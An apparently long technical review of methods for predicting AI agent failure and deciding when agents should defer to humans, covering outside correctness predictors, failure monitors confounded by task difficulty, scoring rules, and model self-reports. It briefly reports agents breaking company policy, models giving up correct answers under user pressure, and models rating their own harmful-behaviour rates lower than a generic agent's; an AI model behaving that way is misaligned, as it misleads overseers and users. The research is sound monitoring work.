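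The AUROC figures are more informative, since Platt scaling would not change the ranking. HTC's lead over stated confidence is 0.10 on SimpleQA and 0.11 on GPQA, but only 0.03 on HLE, which is not much more than the variation between repeated fits. On HLE, then, HTC mainly learned that the agent seldom succeeds. When the agent wrongly answered a question about the tuning of a German folk song, its last-step confidence was 0.973 and HTC's estimate was 0.052, but a low estimate was a safe guess for any question in that set.

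Zhang and colleagues also compared HTC with five more flexible methods on 100 to 400 SimpleQA runs. Two were neural networks that read the raw sequence of token probabilities. The other three, including one more neural network, used the 48 features. HTC had the lowest average error, and its results varied much less between samples. The sequence-reading networks had thousands of weights, far too many to fit with a few hundred examples. This agrees with the older finding that simple formulas are hard to beat when there is little data.

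HTC needs the complete run, so it can stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer but can't undo a payment the agent has already made. It also needs the agent's token probabilities.

### Generalized Correctness Models

A predictor can also read the question and the answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do this. They gave each predictor a question, another model's answer and that model's name, and asked whether the answer was correct. The probability the predictor assigned to "yes" was its estimate of the chance that the answer was correct. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 graded answers per target model.

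One study first tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, both now several generations old, to predict their own results and each other's on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In one condition the predictor had only the question, and in the other it also had the answer.

| Predictor | Whose answers | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
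|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Its own | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen's | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama's | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Its own | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted both its own results and Llama's better than Llama did. It got 83.5% of the exam right, compared with Llama's 78.3%, so it is better able to spot a wrong answer.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise that, from the question alone, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's predictions about Llama 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence, because always predicting "correct" would have been right about as often. The AUROCs are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Comparing the average AUROC of the two self-predictions with that of the two cross-predictions cancels out the difference in ability between the models, because each average includes each model once as predictor and once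 as target. The self-prediction average is about 0.01 higher when the predictor has only the question, and about 0.02 lower when it also has the answer.

This comparison is fair because both predictors had the same kind of training data. In another fair comparison, five smaller models judged their own and each other's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B ranked the other four models' answers better than they ranked their own, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 against 0.59 to 0.72. It did slightly worse on its own answers, at 0.79. An operator can therefore gain a good deal by having a stronger model check a weaker one, even without any records, but this isn't possible if the agent already runs on the best model available.

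Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a general predictor on the combined results of eight models. They compared it with specific predictors, each a Qwen3-8B trained on a single model's results. On MMLU, the general predictor had a higher AUROC for all eight models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. Calibration was about equally good, with average errors of 0.024 for the general predictor and 0.026 for the specific ones.

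| Model being predicted | Source of the estimate | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Itself, untrained | 79.8% | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| | Specific predictor | 80.4% | 0.029 | 0.803 |
| | General predictor | 82.2% | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained on its own record | 81.4% | 0.035 | 0.835 |
| | General predictor | 83.4% | 0.021 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, untrained | 87.0% | 0.074 | 0.861 |
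| | Specific predictor | 87.3% | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| | General predictor | 87.1% | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The predictors had a great deal of outcome data and Llama had none, so the large gap for Llama is not a fair measure of what an external predictor adds. The rows for Qwen3-8B come closer to a fair comparison, because both estimates come from the same model after training. The general predictor leads there by 0.03 because it also learned from seven other models' records, not because it is external.

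Qwen3-32B is the most relevant case for current agents because it is a reasoning model and stronger than its judge. The general predictor was not trained on Qwen3-32B's results. Without any training, Qwen3-32B ranked its own answers almost as well as the predictors did. Its remaining weakness was calibration, which a simple refit can often fix.

Xiao and colleagues tested what the predictors rely on by removing information from their input. When predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were right, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.890 with the full answer, 0.852 with only the chosen letter, and 0.781 with only the question. The wording of an answer carries some information about whether it is right, but the predictor achieved more than two thirds of its improvement over chance from the question alone, before the model had answered.

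Better ranking lets a system answer more questions at the same error rate. At a selective risk of 5%, the general predictor gave Llama 3 70B 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own confidence did, and 10.8% more than the specific predictor did.

The general predictor transferred less well to new kinds of question than to new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as well as a specific predictor trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC 0.896 and 0.895). But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the specific predictor. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 marked answers, cut the error to 0.031 and raised its accuracy from 82.8% to 84.4%, the same as the specific predictor's.

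### Hard tasks and failing runs

The AUROCs for HTC and the correctness models compare answers to different questions. A predictor can therefore score well by detecting which questions are harder, without using any information about how a particular attempt went.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easier task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the harder task a 90% risk. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, even though it uses no information from the runs themselves. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score.

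Because AUROC compares successes with failures in pairs, it splits into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts by the same model at the same task. In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs are of this kind. In the large collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, the share was at most 0.07%. At that level, replacing a monitor that ranks these pairs at random with one that ranks them perfectly would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.001.

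The study used repeated attempts at the same tasks, mostly programming ones, to measure the two abilities separately. The table shows results for 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models. The predictor in the first four rows used features of the run so far, such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions. The predictor in the last row used only the model's failure rate on the task.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
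|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The run contains some information about the outcome, but it builds up slowly. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from 2 turns to 20, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Probes that read two other models' internal activations averaged 0.51 within tasks over the first ten turns. EarlyEval, a published monitor built to catch failures early, showed the same pattern. Before the agent had done anything, the monitor's pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72, but its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.50. Even at the end of the run, its AUROC within tasks was below 0.58.

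Failures may also be harder to detect in better agents. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because there were only about 60 pairs per model.

Some monitors also benefit in testing from information they wouldn't have in use. Testing a monitor a quarter of the way through each run in effect reveals the run's final length, which isn't known at that point in use. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor and found that its AUROC within tasks was 0.63 at the quarter mark but 0.57 at a fixed number of turns, with a similar amount of the run to read. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.61.

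*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same confound in single reasoning traces. Earlier work had reported that a probe could predict from a model's first few tokens whether it would solve a maths problem. Bulut's reconstruction of that probe had an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens when it compared answers to different problems, but 0.496 when it compared attempts at the same problem. A score based only on the success rate of the other attempts at a problem reached an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1.

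Bulut also points out that when a data set has one attempt per problem, w is zero, so the AUROC provides no evidence about individual attempts. The main results for HTC and the correctness models used one attempt per question from each model, so they don't show that either predictor could tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

Pooling data sets makes the problem worse. The full version of HTC had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.79 on separate sets of questions, but the same method reached 0.843 when Zhang and colleagues combined seven sets. The five measures of length alone reached 0.783 on the combined data, higher than all 48 features together had scored on six of the seven sets separately. Length helps identify which set a question comes from, and the agent did much better on some sets than on others.

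Difficulty is still useful for deferral, because an operator who must choose which cases to give the agent in the first place needs to know how hard they are. In one collection of 6,727 runs, the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same task predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 for features of the current run. Combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.923 and did not improve on the Brier score of 0.103 from the success rate alone.

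But few operators have such a table, because most real cases arrive only once. They have to estimate difficulty from the task's description, which works less well. A predictor that used a software issue's text and project name had pooled AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.62 in two collections. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite another predictor that reached 0.84 on a different set of programming tasks by using more features of each task.

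Stopping an agent partway through a task requires telling which runs of the same task will fail, and external predictors can barely do this early in a run. Training an agent to report its own confidence had a similar limit in Hathidara's household experiments, where the gain came from telling different tasks apart. Neither external predictors nor the agent's own estimates are clearly better at judging runs of the same task.

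The evidence doesn't rule out a modest early signal. The study probed the internal activations of two models, and for one of them it could exclude a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 but not one of 0.53. Bulut's preregistered test was less precise. Adding early signals to a description of the problem changed the AUROC by 0.026, with a confidence interval from −0.054 to 0.167.

### Scores that pass a bad probability

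A predictor can also do well on the usual measures while its probabilities are badly wrong. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) gives an example from Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The agent, running on Gemma 4 31B, nearly always stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Platt scaling changed the AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the logarithmic score by 5.67 units. The logarithmic score for each prediction is ln(q), where q is again the probability given to what happened.

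The size of that improvement depends on the choice of score. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, but it is only 3.0 for a confidence of 0.95 in a failed run, so most of the loss must have come from failed runs that the agent had been certain would succeed. The comparison with a constant forecast is easier to interpret. The raw confidence scored 5.66 below a forecast that always gave the overall success rate, and the recalibrated confidence scored 0.008 above it. Recalibration made the confidence values safe to compare with a threshold, but they were still almost useless for predicting which runs would succeed.

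Curves of selective risk against coverage have the same limitation as AUROC because they also depend only on the order of the cases. Agents are harder to evaluate because a run produces an estimate at every step, and researchers often reduce these estimates to one number, such as their average, before scoring them.

Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 50% throughout a two-step task, but it reports 90% at the first step and 10% at the second. The average of the reports is 50%, which gets the best possible expected Brier score, 0.25. But an operator who compared each report with a threshold would have let the agent continue at the first step and stopped it at the second, with no good reason for either decision. Scoring the steps separately reveals the problem, because each report has an expected Brier score of 0.41.

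Raghu and colleagues propose scoring every step this way and adding up the scores, with more weight on the early steps, where a wrong estimate can still affect what follows. For a four-step run, their default weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They prove that an agent gets the best expected score only by reporting its true chance of success at every step.

Evaluations can also go wrong by leaving out unfinished runs. Raghu and colleagues collected 500 runs in WebShop, an online shopping simulator. The agent's malformed output ended 192 of them and another 145 reached the step limit, so only 163 had a recorded outcome. The runs that reached the limit averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for the completed runs, and were probably harder. Yet the agent's average stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. A test on the completed runs alone would have missed the agent's failure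 to recognise when it was in trouble.

For statistical reasons, Raghu and colleagues exclude the malformed runs and treat the outcomes of runs that hit the limit as unknown. An operator deciding when to defer should usually count both as failures, because the customer got no result. Fitting a predictor only to the 163 completed runs would discard the other two thirds of the runs.

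## Does the model's own judgement add anything to an outside prediction?

Even if an external predictor is more accurate than the agent's self-assessment, an operator may do better by using both. The question is how much the agent's judgement improves a prediction that already uses the other available information, which psychologists would call its incremental validity.

Comparing accuracy doesn't show whether the model's judgement adds anything to an outside prediction, because equally accurate predictors may be wrong about different cases. Suppose half of a model's runs succeed, and an outside predictor correctly labels about 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures. The model's own judgements are equally accurate. If both are wrong about the same runs, they always agree, and the model's judgement adds nothing. But if their mistakes are unrelated, both predict success on 34% of the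 runs, and 94% of those runs succeed. An operator who requires a 90% chance of success before letting the model act could let it act on about a third of the runs by using both predictions, but on none by using either one alone.

A less accurate judgement can help too. If the agent's judgement is right only 65% of the time, and its mistakes are still unrelated to the predictor's, then 88% of the runs that both predict will succeed do succeed, compared with 80% for the predictor alone.

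The same is true of numerical estimates. If two estimates have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and ρ with each other, and both are on the same scale, then

correlation of their average with the outcome = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2ρ).

How much the model's own judgement adds to an outside prediction depends heavily on how different the two are. If each has a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome, their average has a correlation of 0.52 with it when the two have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, but only 0.41 when they have a correlation of 0.9.

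### Doctors who knew something the score left out

A judge can be less accurate than a formula and still have information that the formula lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus some noise. The formula uses X perfectly but does not include U. The expert sees both, but notices only whether each is above or below average, and is inconsistent. The formula can easily make better predictions, but only the expert's predictions contain any information about U.

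Alur and colleagues devised a test for this kind of knowledge. The analyst finds pairs of cases with identical recorded facts and swaps the expert's two predictions within randomly chosen pairs. If the expert used only the recorded facts, the swapped predictions should be about as accurate as the originals. If swapping usually makes them worse, the expert must have used something else. The analyst doesn't need to know what it was, or to find the best possible formula.

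The team applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each one. The team counted admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back within 30 days. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse.

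The score did at least as well as the doctors. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those with a bad outcome, and were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 80% of patients, including 98% of those with a bad outcome, and been right 60% of the time.

But the doctors could also distinguish between patients who matched on all nine facts used in the score. Among 1,000 pairs of such patients, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs, adding errors in 42 and removing them in only 2. If the doctors had used only the nine facts, the split should have been roughly even. One possible explanation is that doctors ask patients whether they take blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

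The result is strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but it gives little reason to think this information would change many decisions, since only 44 pairs in 1,000 were affected. The doctors' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. An admitted patient is more likely to get an urgent procedure, which makes the admission look correct. Usually a specialist decided on the procedure rather than the emergency doctor, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

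An engineer can run the same test on an agent by pairing runs with the same estimate from the external predictor. If the run with the higher stated confidence succeeds more often, the agent's confidence contains information the predictor missed. However, the doctors had talked to the patients, and an AI agent seldom has a private source of information like that. A second model can read the same task and the same record of the agent's work, although it would need to be given access to the agent's internal activations.

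### What a model's activations contain about its own answers

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these activations contain any information about the model's chances of being right that another model's activations don't. They used three small and now dated models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They fitted logistic regression probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe used that model's own activations as it processed the question, and the others used a different model's activations on the same question. All the probes were trained on the same right and wrong answers, so any difference in their accuracy had to come from the activations.

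On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over other models' activations in predicting its success. Gemma's activations were the best predictor of its success on factual questions, but they were usually the best outside predictor for the other models too, so they may just represent the difficulty of a question better. In maths, probes on other models' activations did as well as probes on the model's own. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model trained on its own record predicts its own correctness no better than another model trained on the same record does.

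But a comparison on full test sets can hide a real difference, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions, and a probe detects perfectly whether B will be right. That probe would also predict A's success correctly on 800 questions, even though it contains no information specific to A. A probe that read A's own activations and was right 80% of the time would look no better.

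Ashuach and colleagues therefore also compared the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, and added a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They didn't refit the probes on these questions. Refitting could have let an outside probe learn to reverse its signal, since B's failure on these questions always means A's success. The table shows the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe.

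| Model being predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

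Where the models disagreed on factual questions, each model's own activations predicted its success slightly better than the outside probes did. In the main experiment with the three small models, the difference was statistically significant for every model on every factual set. The models' own activations had no such advantage in maths. On one set of school arithmetic problems the outside probes were often better, though that set had only about 140 to 220 disagreements per pair of models.

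Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. That is much less than 5 points of AUROC. On TriviaQA, Gemma's lead of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the gap, so the outside probe's AUROC was about 0.50 and that of Gemma's own probe was about 0.53. Both probes were close to guessing on the questions where a model's inside information should matter most.

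The test on disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, the other model is right exactly when the target model is wrong, so anything the probe detects about the other model's particular strengths makes its predictions worse. The gap may therefore overstate how much a model's own activations would add on ordinary questions. But the disadvantage arises only if activations contain something specific to one model, so the gap is still evidence that they do.

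The contrast between facts and maths makes sense if a maths problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends on whether the particular model has learned the fact. Two further results support this explanation. The advantage on factual questions appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, as it might if the model were retrieving a memory. And when the team reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their improvement over chance. Much of what a probe detects is therefore the model's familiarity with the subject, and an operator with enough records could estimate part of that from the model's past success rates on each subject.

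The small advantage of these probes shows that a model contains some information about its own success, but it doesn't show that the model's stated confidence reflects that information.

### What models say about themselves

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could learn using the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a man who learns that he has a fever by reading a thermometer isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read it too.

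Song and colleagues applied the standard to sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Four models each wrote a sentence and then guessed whether their own temperature was high or low. Their guesses were no better than chance, and no better than other models' guesses about the same sentences. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always guessed high.

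An operator may reasonably use an agent's own confidence to decide when the agent should defer, even if a thorough outside check would be as accurate. Having a second model read the agent's long run may be expensive, while asking the agent for its confidence takes only a few words of output.

*Strangers to Themselves* by Blandfort and Pawar (2026) is the largest comparison of self-reports with outside predictions. It covers nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and nine tests of behaviour. Each test measures a behaviour under several conditions, and the task is to predict how often a model shows that behaviour in each one. In one test, for example, the conditions are academic subjects and the behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user insists it is wrong. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

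| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
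| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, was older than most of the models it predicted, but it used their records better than they did. The best predictor used no input from the model it was predicting. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better than small ones at predicting themselves.

Two of the tests are closely related to deferral. One measured accuracy by academic subject. The models' self-reports correlated at 0.06 with their actual accuracy, while the average accuracy of other models correlated at 0.83. The other test measured how often an airline's customer service agent transferred the customer to a human. Self-reports correlated at 0.08 with the actual transfer rate, and other models' behaviour correlated at 0.38, though these two figures are rough because there were only seven conditions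 per model.

Self-knowledge could add little on the accuracy test because the same subjects are hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. By contrast, nearly all the variation was specific to the model in a test of how often the airline agent broke company policy, but neither other models' behaviour (correlation −0.09) nor the models' self-reports (0.01) helped predict the results.

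Blandfort and Pawar also measured incremental validity directly, using the partial correlation between a prediction and the outcome, which is the correlation that remains after removing what other models' behaviour can explain. It was 0.04 for self-reports from a description (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.14) and 0.12 for models that had seen the exact questions (0.05 to 0.20). The second result shows a small but real contribution, though it may come from reading the questions carefully and not from self-knowledge.

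Asking a model about itself also biased the answer. On tests of harmful behaviour, models estimated rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. On the accuracy test, they estimated higher scores for themselves than for the generic agent.

These results all concern how often a model does something, not whether it is right in a particular case. A model that can't estimate how often it gets law questions wrong might still detect that a particular answer about contract law is unreliable. The results are a good reason not to ask an agent which kinds of work it should hand over, but they are weaker evidence about how reliable its confidence is in a finished piece of work.

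*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looks more favourable to self-knowledge. In the study, 18 models made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Five predictor models then guessed how each model would answer in a similar case with one or two facts changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of their wrong guesses.

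To test whether self-knowledge was responsible, the team replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations removed more wrong guesses in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the Qwen family, for example, they removed 34.2%, compared with 31.2% for the replacements. Some of this advantage may come from the models' access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, had an advantage too.

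A model's own explanations have a reliable but small advantage over another model's explanations, which provided 88% to 95% of the same benefit. For a predictor that starts out wrong in 30 cases out of 100, the model's own explanations would correct about one more case than another model's would. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

The two studies are fairly easy to reconcile, because Mayne and colleagues used a model's explanation of one specific answer to predict its answer in a nearly identical case, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many cases. In both studies, other models could provide most of the useful information. Neither study measured whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since the models' explanations helped predict their answers whether or not those answers were correct.

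### Using the agent's judgement as an input

The psychologist Jack Sawyer pointed out in 1966 that comparisons of experts and formulas had mixed up two steps, gathering the data and combining them. An expert can gather data by observing and judging, and a formula can then combine them. Sawyer concluded that gathering data might be the expert's most useful role. In the social work study described earlier, for example, readers couldn't predict a client's progress, but a crude formula could predict it from their ratings.

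The table applies the distinction to an agent.

| Data | The agent combines them | A formula combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded features | The agent reads its error counts and states a probability | A regression uses the error counts |
| The agent's judgements | The agent states its confidence | A regression uses the agent's answers to questions about its work |
| Both | The agent sees the formula's estimate, then states its own | A regression uses the error counts and the agent's stated confidence |

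In the studies that Sawyer reviewed, experts who were given the formula's prediction still did no better than the formula. This is a reason to prefer the right-hand side of the last row, at least until the agent has a record of improving on the formula in particular cases.

Adding the agent's judgement takes one more term. The refund predictor in the previous section computed the log-odds of success from z, the average token probability, and f, the number of failed tool calls. The engineer now fits two versions to the same runs, where s is the agent's stated confidence:

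L = a + bz + cf

L = a′ + b′z + c′f + ds

To guard against overfitting, the engineer compares the two versions' average penalty per prediction on held-out runs. Suppose the average penalty is 0.02 lower for the version with s, and the standard error of the run-by-run differences is 0.015. This result is promising but could easily be chance, so the engineer should collect more runs. Alur and colleagues recommend the same comparison as a complement to their swapping test, which works poorly when there are many recorded facts.

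Fitting also recalibrates the agent's reports, so the formula can use them even if the agent is overconfident. If the reports are useless, d should be close to zero.

Earlier results suggest that whether the model's own judgement improves an outside prediction depends on the agent's training and on the predictor's other inputs. In Hathidara's experiments, confidence reports improved predictions based on step number and output length, but only after training. Kumaran's tests found no overall improvement from adding confidence reports to token probabilities.

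An engineer can also ask the model more than one question. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked a model about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?" Their linear predictor of correctness used the probability that the model gave to "yes" for each question, along with the model's confidence before and after answering. The table shows AUROCs for two older OpenAI models on school maths problems and programming contests. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers.

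| Task | Model | Confidence after answering | Semantic entropy | Follow-up questions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Maths | GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Programming | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Programming | GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The answer to a single question about confidence was almost useless, but the combined answers were informative. The predictor also worked on new data. With Llama 3 70B as the model, it had an AUROC of 0.90 when fitted on one set of factual questions and tested on another, and 0.79 when the sets were swapped. If the provider doesn't release token probabilities, repeated sampling can replace them, which lowers AUROC by less than 0.02.

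Combining answers doesn't always work so well. In the reading tests by Sun, Sun and Geng described earlier, stated confidence usually beat a regression on the model's replies to ten sub-questions. Those sub-questions covered parts of the judgement about the passage, while Sam and colleagues asked the model about its own answer. The tasks and models also differed, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

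Sam and colleagues compared their method only with other signals from the same model, so their results don't show that the model's own judgement adds anything to an outside prediction. The pattern of "yes" probabilities may largely reflect the type and difficulty of the original question, which an outside model could also estimate. An engineer could help settle this by asking a different model the same 50 follow-up questions about the same answers, and by testing whether the first model's replies improve a predictor that already uses the task's features.

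### How much weight to give it

The simplest way of combining human judgement with a statistical model's predictions can work well. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting problems in which both a model and managers made predictions. In all five, a combination of the two beat either one alone. On average it raised R², the share of the variation that the forecasts explain, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two, which implies a rise from about 0.56 to 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed the simplest combination, which gives the model and the manager equal weight.

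Equal weights suit two predictors that are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. When one predictor is much better, equal weights can make the combined prediction less accurate than that predictor alone. Suppose an external predictor has a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, the agent's confidence has a correlation of 0.25 with it, and the two have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. By the formula at the start of this section, their average has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, compared with 0.55 for the external predictor alone. Even the best weights would give a correlation of only 0.56.

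Blandfort and Pawar found much the same with real data. On the part used for tuning, an equal-weight average of other models' behaviour and the model's own prediction had a correlation of 0.51 with measured rates. Other models' behaviour alone had a correlation of about 0.56, as did a combination with fitted weights. An engineer who adds an agent's confidence to a good predictor should therefore fit the confidence's weight to outcomes, and may find that the best weight is small.

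### Better predictions that change no decisions

An improvement in prediction may also have no practical value. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out that extra information has value only if it can change what someone does. They define boundary regret as the expected loss from keeping the original decision after the new information arrives, and prove that the value of asking for the information equals the average boundary regret over all possible answers.

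Suppose an external predictor gives each run in a group a 0.90 chance of success. The agent's stated confidence is high for half of these runs and low for the rest. The table shows how much the operator saves per run by asking the agent, for a weaker and a stronger confidence signal and three sets of costs.

| Cost of an error and of a deferral | Threshold | Success is 94% when sure, 86% when unsure | Success is 98% when sure, 82% when unsure |
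|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the weaker signal is informative, but both 94% and 86% are below the threshold, so the operator defers every run. The stronger signal raises the chance of success to 98% on half of the runs. Letting the agent act on those runs has an expected cost of 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 each, compared with 1 for deferring, which saves 0.60 per run on that half. In the last row, errors cost so little that the agent should always go ahead, so neither signal changes the decision.

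Shah and colleagues show the same effect with five radiologists and an AI model that reads chest X-rays for five conditions, which makes 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition. When a false alarm and a missed diagnosis counted as equally bad, the cases where a radiologist's reading most improved the prediction tended to be those where it was most useful for the decision. The correlation averaged 0.48 and was positive in all 25 pairings. But when a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed diagnosis, the reading had any estimated value for the decision in only 7 pairings. It had no estimated value in an average of 97% of the cases where the radiologist and the AI model disagreed most.

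An agent's judgement is therefore most useful when the predictor's estimate for a run is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, asking 50 follow-up questions about a run with an estimate of 0.40 would almost certainly be a waste, but one good question could be enough to decide what to do with a run at 0.93.

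## When should a special case override the rule?

An engineer can give the agent's judgement a weight in the predictor only if the record contains enough examples of it. Some facts are too rare to be weighted this way, but they decide the case when they occur. Paul Meehl's example, from a 1957 article, is a professor with a broken leg.

### The broken leg

A sociologist has an equation that gives a 0.90 probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody would stick to the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are rare.

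Four features make this override safe. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. It almost certainly keeps a person at home. Its effect doesn't depend on other factors, such as how keen the person is on films. And the inference doesn't rely on any doubtful theory.

Meehl contrasts the professor with a patient called Jones, whose clinician wants to set the formula aside based on an interpretation of Jones's psychology. Another clinician might interpret Jones differently. Even if the first interpretation is right, it may be only loosely connected to the outcome, its effect may depend on Jones's other traits, and the theory behind it may be wrong. Grove and Meehl argue that parole boards, therapists and admissions committees usually make exceptions for this weaker kind of reason.

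Facts that are each rare can matter a great deal in total. Grove and Meehl point out that there may be many different ones, each affecting only a few people. If 50 unrelated facts each occur in 0.2% of cases, about one case in ten has at least one of them.

Some of these facts are foreseeable. Meehl used the term "stop item" for a fact that settles a case regardless of the formula's other inputs. A stop item written down in advance is part of the mechanical procedure, so everyone applies it the same way and an analyst can check how well it works. For facts that nobody foresaw, Meehl's remedy was to have the judge record their confidence in each override and to check later whether the high-confidence overrides were right.

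### Why exceptions tend to fail

Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to show that experts' overrides are usually wrong. Suppose an expert and a formula each predict success or failure in 100 cases, and disagree on 20. They are equally accurate on the other 80, and exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The expert would therefore be more accurate overall if right in more than 10 of the 20. Experts are seldom more accurate than formulas, so they must usually be wrong when they disagree with one.

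People find this hard to accept because they remember cases where an exception would have prevented a mistake and forget cases where it would have caused one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 article, quoted by CogSci Summaries, that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

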